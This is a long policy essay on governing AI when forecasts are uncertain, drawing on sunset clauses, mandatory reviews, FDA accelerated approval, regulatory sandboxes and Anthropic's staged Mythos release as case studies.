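The 2022 tournament offers little support for judging long-range forecasters by their short-range results, as governments would like to do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards optimism or pessimism.

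In the one-year survey, Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This makes sense, because people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland at one point expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether progress on benchmarks brings AGI closer, so another year of good benchmark forecasts would do little to show which of them is right.

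In contrast, the study by Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists were more accurate than non-specialists at both five and 25 years, and that their accuracy declined more slowly. But the questions for different horizons overlapped, so the long-range scores partly measured short-range accuracy. For example, Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and anyone who predicted this in 1997 got credit at all three horizons.

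The tournament may also have missed a real connection, since only 38 of its questions have resolved so far and many of those have nothing to do with AI. More resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Experts' long-range forecasts are also still changing. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of LEAP's experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The panel defined AGI as AI that outdoes most professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert's best guess for its arrival was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after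 2065.

Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to prepare. The government has to start by 2029 if AGI arrives in 2039, but can wait until 2055 if it arrives in 2065. The forecast is good enough to justify starting a cheap safeguard soon, but much too vague for a government to decide when to pay for an expensive one.

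## What sunset clauses and scheduled reviews have achieved

When long-range forecasts are this vague, governments will often have to adopt a rule now and promise to review it later. They have made such promises for decades. In 1978 US President Jimmy Carter ordered agencies to review their existing rules periodically. Ronald Reagan issued a similar order in 1981, and in 1992 George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to review all their rules. Only the 1992 review left a public record of what agencies had done. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised both Reagan and Bush, found it hard to identify specific changes it had produced.

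### How few agencies kept their promises

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveys how often US agencies update old rules in light of new knowledge. It covers 32 review initiatives, most in environmental, health and safety regulation. An initiative counted as planned adaptation only if it had both a promised review and an organised effort to gather evidence for it.

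For more than half of the 32, McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had carried them out and changed something important. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and there was no sign that any agency had kept them. The White House budget office asked the public in 2002 which rules needed changing, received 71 suggestions, and had apparently given up the exercise by 2004.

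Other initiatives failed in one of two ways. Some agencies altered or scrapped rules without trying to find out what the rules had achieved ("changing without learning"). Others did the research but left the rules alone ("learning without changing"). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its safety rules, but its staff knew of no rule that the agency had adjusted as a result. California's yearly review of its frontier AI definitions could easily leave the definitions unchanged too, because nobody has to act on its recommendations.

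Five of the 32 initiatives remained: air-quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The share of all rules that agencies properly review is probably much lower, because McCray and colleagues found many of their cases by asking lawyers and officials for examples of review. The search was also informal, and some of the 32 were orders covering the whole government, which makes the ratio a poor estimate for rules in general.

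In all five cases, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who decide on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to change its own requirements. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's advice. The Board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them. Unlike METR, which needed Anthropic's permission, the Board can investigate without an airline's permission.

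Regular reviews of the nutrition standards depended on funding. Scientists at the National Academies used to update the recommendations for people about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995, and since then they have reviewed a nutrient only when there were enough sponsors. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine sponsors.

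Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid reviews. Their budgets barely cover new rules, and it is awkward to force a company to comply with a rule that may soon be gone. *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* (Wansley 2016) also cites pressure from the regulated companies. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear losing if they have to fight over the same rule repeatedly. These reasons would explain why outsiders, usually Congress, had to impose the reviews that worked.

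### Air-quality standards

McCray and colleagues consider the US air-quality standards the most fully developed example. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years, starting in 1980. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy staff then advise whether to change the limit, and the head of the agency decides.

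EPA has rarely kept to the schedule. By the end of 2020 it should have completed nine reviews of its standard for particulate matter, or soot, but had completed five. Several reviews of the various standards began only after somebody sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2015) notes that a court order was partly responsible for EPA's December 2012 revision.

The reviews have still changed the soot standard a great deal:

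| Year of decision | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1971 | First limits, on airborne particles of all sizes |
| 1987 | Limits now cover only particles smaller than 10 micrometres |
| 1997 | New limits on particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | Daily limit on these fine particles cut from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| 2012 | Yearly limit on fine particles cut from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | No change |
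| 2024 | Yearly limit on fine particles cut from 12 to 9 |

The 1987 and 1997 revisions were the most important because they changed what EPA measured. Early regulators worried about visible black smoke, but later research found that the smallest particles did the most harm. EPA could not have acted on this finding if its reviews could only adjust the original number. Compute thresholds may also need to be replaced with a different measure if training compute stops being a good indicator of danger.

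Congress also gave EPA considerably more money for soot research than the agency had requested, and the National Academies helped to plan a ten-year programme aimed at the questions the next reviews would have to answer. The effort was probably worthwhile. The White House budget office attributed about three quarters of the estimated benefits of federal regulation to Clean Air Act rules, and one analyst attributed 90% of those to controlling soot. Both figures are very uncertain, but together they would put soot control's share at about two thirds of the total.

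Reviews can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023) recounts that EPA relaxed its ozone limit in 1979 and tightened it in 1997, 2008 and 2015, though the early limits are hard to compare because EPA changed what it measured.

The latest soot review shows how politics can affect the process. In 2018, EPA announced a faster procedure and disbanded a panel of specialists that had advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). It kept the limit unchanged in 2020. A new administration reconsidered the limit and tightened it in 2024. In November 2025, under President Trump again, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own 2024 rule. The court refused in June 2026, according to King's *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (2026). EPA can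 still replace the limit, but it has to go through the normal procedure and justify the change.

Meanwhile, EPA missed its February 2026 deadline for listing the areas that exceed its 2024 soot limit. Environmental groups and ten states sued, and in July a judge gave the agency until 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). A newly listed area normally has until the end of the sixth calendar year after listing to meet the limit, so some Americans may wait until the end of 2033 for the cleaner air that EPA promised in 2024. Mandatory review has done an impressive job of keeping the standard roughly in line with the science for decades, but rules on dangerous AI models would have to take effect sooner than this.

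### Making inaction end the rule

A sunset clause puts more pressure on a legislature than a review clause does, because the rule expires if legislators do nothing. A rule with only a review clause stays in force even if they skip the review.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause depends on whether it would be worse to lose a good rule or keep a bad one. Suppose a legislature fails to act by the deadline with probability n, and decides correctly whenever it acts. The rule is worth keeping with probability g. Losing a good rule does harm G, and keeping a bad one does harm B. The expected harm is n × g × G under a sunset clause, which ends the rule if the legislature doesn't act, and n × (1 − g) × B under a review clause, which leaves it in place. If n is the same for both, the sunset clause is better only if (1 − g) × B is greater than g × G. For a rule with an 80% chance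 of being worth keeping, B would have to be more than four times G.

Advocates of sunset clauses reply that n is lower under a sunset clause, because a deadline makes legislators act. If the legislature would ignore 90% of ordinary reviews but only 10% of sunset dates, the sunset clause would be better for the same rule whenever B was more than about 0.44 times G. The argument therefore depends on whether deadlines make legislators re-examine a rule rather than renew it automatically or let it lapse by accident.

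The American states provide the longest record. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within roughly five years. Most of these laws set dates on which state agencies and licensing boards would close unless the legislature renewed them. Legislatures spent a lot of time reviewing hundreds of small boards and closed few important ones. When Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws, although he found that reviews had often improved how agencies worked. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported in 2015 that they had found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. People who already hold a licence argue for keeping the requirement, and licensed AI verifiers would probably do the same.

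Texas has one of the more durable sunset systems, with a permanent commission and staff to review agencies. In 2017, however, its legislature adjourned without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had wanted a special session to pass an unrelated bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the board's approaching expiry helped force one. Legislators then renewed the board but did not pass the bathroom bill.

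Surveillance law is a better test of whether deadlines make legislators reconsider laws, because the powers matter and many people want to limit them. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new deadline. One of these two let the government demand business records. Congress renewed it several times between 2009 and 2011, while the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect the phone records of most Americans.

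Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed this in 2013, and when the power next came up for renewal in 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection. The sunset clause was useful because it forced a vote after the public had learned about the collection. The earlier deadlines did little because the public and many members of Congress lacked the relevant facts. If an AI agency's powers came up for renewal while most of its evidence was confidential, legislators could likewise renew them without knowing the relevant facts.

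### Lapses that few people wanted

The government also lost the power over business records in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal. Many people welcomed that, but few seem to have wanted the chemical-security rules to disappear in 2023. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants holding dangerous chemicals to have government-approved security plans and to check their staff against the terrorist watchlist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Senator Rand Paul, who thought the programme was burdensome and partly duplicated others, objected in the Senate on 26 July. The Senate then left for its summer recess, and the rules expired on 28 July.

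When Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire in 2023, about 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow them. Some of the affected companies were unhappy. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023) quotes the chemical distributors' association complaining that plants would have to deal with national security threats on their own.

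More than three years later, Congress has not brought the programme back. *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by the federal audit office, GAO, reports that plants still cannot check their staff against the watchlist, because only the government can do so. The number of officials working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The agency was losing staff in other areas too, so the lapse may explain only part of this fall. But even if Congress revived the programme, it could not simply restart, because most of its experts have left.

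The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire on 30 September 2025, the last day of the government's budget year, and it lapsed during a funding dispute that was mostly about other things. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and then renewed it until September. Another stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Industry groups want an extension to 2035.

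A long renewal has support in both parties, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, will not allow one without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call there had not been "too much change" in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants.

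Daniel also wants the law to cover newer threats, including distillation attacks, which copy an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the Senate debate has been about Paul's amendment, and so far Congress has only passed short renewals, which moved the expiry date without updating the law's definitions.

### How countries tightened the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is probably the best example of planned revision. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The first version of the treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Later changes brought forward the deadlines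 for other chemicals.

The members of the Montreal Protocol re-examine its controls at least every four years, after panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to them. They can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment". They try to agree unanimously, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. The adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

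The member countries have so far always agreed without a vote, but a country that refuses to compromise knows it could be outvoted. In the US Senate, by contrast, one member could stop the renewal of the chemical-security rules in an afternoon.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. In 2016 the members agreed to control hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to warm the climate. The amendment took effect in 2019, but the United States didn't ratify it until 2022. Drafters of an AI treaty could similarly let members change technical limits by vote and require ratification for new kinds of restriction.

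The Montreal Protocol's voting rules were only one reason it was easy to revise. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and several expected to sell the replacements. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1991 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Scientists could also calculate roughly how much ozone a tonne of each chemical would destroy. Nobody can calculate how much harm a given amount of training computation will do, and AI companies have no harmless substitute to sell.

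The early limits were too weak, and the CFCs released before governments tightened them did so much damage that scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066. Starting with a weak rule and tightening it was acceptable because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer will eventually recover.

### Whether AI laws should expire

Adam Thierer, an advocate of permissionless innovation, proposed in 2012 that every new technology law should expire after 18 months. Legislators could reenact any law they still thought sensible. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has made a more moderate case for combining sunset clauses with experimental laws and evaluating the results. For AI, the main attraction is that a mistaken rule would lapse without a majority having to repeal it. Opponents may also accept a temporary law when they would block a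 permanent one. Jacob Gersen, another legal scholar, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws are especially useful against new risks because the legislature decides again once it knows more.

Utah's 2024 law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI was due to expire in May 2025. That spring, the legislature narrowed the disclosure duty and extended the law to July 2027. It is encouraging that the deadline produced a real revision, but disclosure is a light burden, and Utah's legislature is far less gridlocked than Congress.

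Companies object to the uncertainty that sunset clauses create. When Congress renewed the cybersecurity law in February 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that repeated short renewals and lapses had made it hard for companies to plan. Frequent deadlines also give a good law more chances to lapse by accident. If that risk is 10% at each renewal, a law that needs renewing every ten years has a 90% chance of surviving its first decade, while one that needs it every two years has a 59% chance. An 18-month limit is worse still for rules that take a year or more to have any effect, because legislators would have to vote before seeing results.

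The effect on lobbying may be more serious. Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax breaks help politicians raise money, since the companies that benefit have to ask for renewal repeatedly. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The few leading AI developers would have lawyers arguing their case at every renewal of an AI law, while the people it protected might have lost interest, particularly if the law had worked and nothing had gone wrong.

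A law can also expire at a bad time. A reporting duty might lapse during a budget dispute, just as models were acquiring a dangerous ability, and the agency could never recover the missing reports. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the expiry date away from budget deadlines, or by extending the law automatically until both chambers had voted on renewal.

The comparison of G and B suggests using sunset clauses selectively. They suit powers that would be dangerous if they became permanent, such as emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on such orders is a good example, since renewing an order does not depend on Congress. Sunset clauses are a poor choice for incident reporting or security standards, where a duty to review is safer because a mistaken rule wastes some money but an accidental lapse could do much more harm.

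### Making a duty to review work

Mandatory reviews have worked when someone funded the evidence, the law set a deadline for a decision, and someone else could enforce that deadline. The highway-safety studies had only the funding. The nutrition reviews became irregular when they lost their funding, and the early votes on surveillance had a deadline but lacked the facts. The soot reviews met all three conditions. The Clean Air Act lets members of the public sue EPA for missing a deadline.

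A strong reason to give reviews to agencies is that a court can order an agency to make an overdue decision but can't order Congress to vote. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission decide whether to propose changes, so a court has little to enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could perhaps order an overdue review of the compute threshold, but the agency still could not lower the threshold.

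Lawsuits are slow, and a legislature might need something faster for AI. In 1984 Congress told EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies could no longer put the remaining wastes in landfills, a provision lawyers call a "hammer". EPA finished on time, partly because the companies badly wanted it to. An AI law could work similarly, with a strict limit that takes effect automatically unless the agency sets a better one by a fixed date. Industry would have a reason to want the review, but the legislature would have to choose a strict limit that it was willing to see in force.

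## What staged approvals and regulatory sandboxes have achieved

Under staged approval, a regulator permits a product for limited use, watches what happens, and then widens or withdraws the permission. The regulator does not have to predict how harmful the product will be, because the first users' experience should reveal it, but the damage has to stay tolerable in the meantime. A company also has a reason to want a review if it can't sell more widely until it passes one.

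Suppose a product does harm h to each user per year, N people use it, and the regulator takes T years to notice the harm and withdraw the product. The total harm is about h × N × T. A regulator who relies on a forecast has to estimate h in advance, whereas one who relies on staged approval limits N and T. If h is $10,000 (an invented figure), a three-month trial with 1,000 users causes $2.5 million of harm, and a general release to a million users that takes four years to reverse causes $40 billion. The formula assumes that each user adds a little harm, so it doesn't show that a small trial is safe when a single user could cause a catastrophe with the product.

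### Cancer drugs that reach patients early

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a new drug helps patients live longer or better. Since 1992 it has also granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails. Important drugs have reached patients about three years sooner this way.

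*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022, counting a drug once for each use. By August 2024, 102 of them had full approval, 30 had lost their approval, and 34 were still waiting for a decision. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal a median of 3.8 years, but a quarter of the withdrawals took almost eight years or longer.

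Full approval does not mean that a drug works well. Only a third of the 102 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer. Tibau and colleagues also graded the trials on a European scale of clinical benefit, and counted withdrawn uses as having little benefit. On that basis, 46 of the 128 graded uses (36%) offered substantial benefit and 53 (41%) offered little. Whether early approval is worthwhile depends on how much dying patients gain from getting one of the better drugs three years early, and how much others lose by taking a drug that does not help.

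Many confirmatory trials run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that about a third of these had passed their original completion date. More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 American cancer drug approvals that were based on trials without a control group and still awaited confirmation, which was overdue for 18 of them.

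The delays are not random. The table shows the median number of years to full approval for the 102 successful uses.

| Circumstance | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial already under way at accelerated approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| FDA's most serious safety warning on the label | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Confirmatory trial showed substantial benefit | 2.3 | 3.9 |

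Trials of the best drugs tend to finish first, so Tibau and colleagues advise doctors to treat a late trial as a warning. A regulator could likewise treat an AI company's overdue safety report as weak evidence of a problem.

A design flaw in accelerated approval helps to explain the delays. The FDA does not limit how many patients can take the drug, so the company can sell to the whole approved market from the first day. It gains fairly little in sales from a successful trial and could lose them all if the trial fails. A company has a much stronger incentive to produce evidence when it needs that evidence to reach the larger market.

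### Twelve years of Makena

For years, doctors gave weekly injections of a synthetic hormone to pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, to try to prevent another. The main evidence was a trial published in 2003, which the researchers stopped early because the results looked so good. According to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*, 36.3% of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those who received a placebo. In February 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to a branded version, Makena, accepting fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and requiring a second trial. Pharmacies had been preparing the hormone for $10 to $20 an injection. The manufacturer set Makena's price at $1,500, then cut it to $690 after protests.

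The second trial, PROLONG, took until 2018 to enrol its roughly 1,700 participants, and its results appeared in 2019. Among women who received the hormone, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of the placebo group, and their babies were no healthier. In 2020, FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth* later pooled the randomised trials and also found no benefit. But the manufacturer was entitled to a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022, and the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

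Women therefore kept receiving an apparently useless drug for four years after the trial that was meant to settle whether it worked. Withdrawing it was harder because doctors had no replacement. *Targeting FKBP51 prevents stress-induced preterm birth* notes that the withdrawal left no approved treatment for preventing premature birth.

The approval also weakened the later evidence. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, their patients had little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. About three quarters of the participants came from other countries, mostly Russia and Ukraine. The manufacturer argued that the trial's failure proved little because these women had been at lower risk than the Americans in the 2003 trial. A regulator who plans to learn from a limited release should arrange the comparison before the product becomes generally available, because people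 may not accept being in the control group afterwards.

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. The same law sped up withdrawals and made companies report on their trials every six months. The FDA used its new power in March 2024, when it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab because the confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients.

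The figures in the table suggest that starting trials early could save almost three years, but companies may start early with the drugs they have most confidence in, which would have finished sooner anyway. It is too early to measure what the reform has achieved, because the study by Tibau and colleagues covers only drugs approved up to 2022, and even successful drugs take about three years to reach full approval.

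### Europe's attempt to widen approval gradually

The European Medicines Agency tried to add a limit on patients, which the American programme lacks. In its adaptive pathways pilot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, a company could plan to seek approval first for a small group of patients with the greatest need, then apply to extend it to more people as evidence arrived, partly from ordinary medical records. The agency received 62 proposals and discussed a minority in depth.

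Courtney Davis and colleagues criticized the idea in the medical journal BMJ in 2016. They expected it to lower the standard of evidence before approval in exchange for later studies, which companies often fail to complete, and they doubted that regulators would withdraw drugs with disappointing results. The agency replied that it was using existing legal tools and had not lowered its standards. American experience supports the critics' concern about late studies more than their doubt about withdrawals. Thirty cancer uses have been withdrawn there, 23% of those with a final decision. The pilot cannot settle the dispute because it consisted mostly of early discussions about drugs still in development.

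Limits on which patients may receive a drug are also hard to enforce. Doctors can usually prescribe an approved drug to patients outside the approved group, and seriously ill people will ask for it. When this happens, a staged approval exposes more people to the drug than the regulator intended, without producing much usable evidence about them.

### Genetic engineering, which started under strict rules

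In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that common gut bacteria might acquire genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance and escape from the lab. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

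In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar conference's recommendations on recombinant DNA research into guidelines. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory security, the highest of which required sealed facilities. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. Many large cultures were banned too. These rules physically limited exposure, whereas the FDA let the manufacturer of the drug Makena sell it to every eligible patient.

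Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. Researchers also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and feeding them to mice or injecting them. The mice almost never became infected. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines in late 1978 and several more times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the special precautions.

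Starting with strict rules made some experiments harder to carry out. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to find a secure enough room. But the restrictions lasted only a few years, and the biotechnology industry grew quickly afterward. The rules were easy to loosen partly because Congress had considered several bills and passed none, so the agency could amend its own guidelines without a new law. Scientists who wanted to do the experiments also pressed constantly for looser rules. Their pressure was useful, but it created a conflict of interest because many of the agency's advisers came from the same field. The government responded by adding more outsiders to the advisory committee.

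The comparison with Makena suggests starting with the stricter rule when a product might do serious harm, because companies will work hard to loosen a limit, and the patients who would gain from a tighter one may not know that the limit matters. The case for starting strict is much weaker if nobody can devise a test that would justify loosening the rule, since it could then stay in place simply for lack of evidence.

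### What financial sandboxes measured

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on real customers under supervision, often with a limit on the number of customers and with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and by 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology.

Companies clearly gained. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that British firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms, and that their chance of raising any rose by half. Investors may have valued the regulator's guidance or taken admission as a sign of quality. If they took it as a sign of quality, some of the money may have come at the expense of equally good firms that the regulator turned away.

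The amount of money companies raised doesn't show whether regulators learned to write better rules. Measuring that would require comparing regulators with and without sandboxes to see which corrected bad rules sooner or prevented more losses to customers. The evidence is mostly agencies' own accounts of what they found useful. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a World Bank report according to which sandboxes are likely to help regulators, but the extra administration can outweigh the benefits when an agency lacks staff. Critics use the term "riskwashing" for a sandbox that mainly makes risky products look officially approved.

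### The AI Act's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. Companies take part voluntarily, developing and testing a system under a plan agreed with the authority. If they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they do not face fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage.

Most countries were far from ready a year before the deadline of 2 August 2026. In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin reports. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The European Commission published draft common rules only in December 2025, so countries had to recruit staff and design procedures without knowing what the final rules would require.

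The EU then postponed the deadline for countries' sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027. The amending law was published on 24 July, nine days before the sandboxes were due, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's AI Office may now also run a sandbox for the whole EU. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on principles for sandboxes of every kind, including procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. They also asked for guidance on evaluating the results, which financial regulators should have arranged in 2016.

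Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025, and in December the Spanish authority used that experience to publish useful guidelines on complying with the Act. The sandbox has helped show how to apply the law, but nobody can infer from 12 supervised systems how often such systems will harm people once thousands are in use. Marcelin also warns that companies may choose whichever country supervises them least. An authority that competes for applicants has a reason to be lenient, and if it is, it will learn less from each test.

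### Why a hard limit can beat a tax

Economic theory supports sandboxes more strongly than evidence from practice does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask how a regulator should treat a developer who knows more than the regulator does and gains more from going ahead. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer raises its level in irreversible steps and privately learns more about it along the way. The level might be the computation used to train a model or the number of people using it. The regulator does not know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how soon.

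In an example with invented figures, the developer and the public would each gain 10 from the next step if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer would lose 10 and the public would lose 90. The developer would want to continue whenever the chance that the technology is beneficial exceeds 50%, but the public would want to continue only if that chance exceeds 90%.

| Developer's estimate that the technology is beneficial | Developer wants to | Public would want it to |
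|---|---|---|
| 40% | Stop | Stop |
| 70% | Continue | Stop |
| 95% | Continue | Continue |

A developer's decision to stop gives the regulator reliable information, because anything bad enough to stop the developer would also make the public want to stop. The regulator learns much less when the developer continues, since the developer might be 70% confident, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", or 95% confident.

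The regulator in the model looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns. This policy has a fixed entry fee, no charge for each step, and an absolute limit. Charging for each step could make the developer stop early when the public would want it to continue. The limit protects the public if the developer becomes only weakly optimistic.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their policy achieves the highest guarantee possible. Because the developer might learn nothing, no policy can guarantee more than the best result available on today's beliefs. Their policy sets the limit at the level that maximises the developer's and the regulator's combined expected gain on those beliefs, and sets the fee equal to the developer's share. If the developer then learns something and stops early, the regulator also prefers that it stop. Otherwise, it stops at the limit. The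 average result is therefore at least as good as if the developer had learned nothing.

In the one-step example, a tax of 8 would also work, because the developer would then continue only above 90%. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that over many steps, under a wide class of taxes, some pattern of learning leads to unlimited losses for the public. The worst patterns involve rare disasters. Each step without one makes the developer slightly more confident, just enough to pay the tax and take another step. An AI company that has released several models without a catastrophe could easily reason the same way.

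A drawback of the limit is that it also stops a developer at 95%. The regulator can raise it later, but in the model it should do so only when its own beliefs change, never because the developer seems confident. It therefore needs its own tests and people who can interpret them, which is a good argument for the public expertise that Winter and Bullock want. To set the first limit, the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. A sandbox narrows what the regulator has to forecast to the worst the product could do within the limit.

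The model includes only one developer. If several are racing, each may continue even when it expects a loss from doing so, because stopping would let a competitor take the market. Most of the useful signal from early stopping would then disappear, and the limit would have to provide nearly all the protection.

### Claude Mythos in stages

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is the best recent example of staged release in AI. The company chose the stages itself, and most of the evidence comes from its own account.

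| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations can use Claude Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards, and vetted organisations can use Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government intervenes, and Anthropic suspends both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
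| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for all users |

Because the model was good at finding software flaws, Anthropic first gave it to organisations that defend important systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by late May the company and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. This stage produced evidence and gave defenders a head start, but the head start was limited because finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

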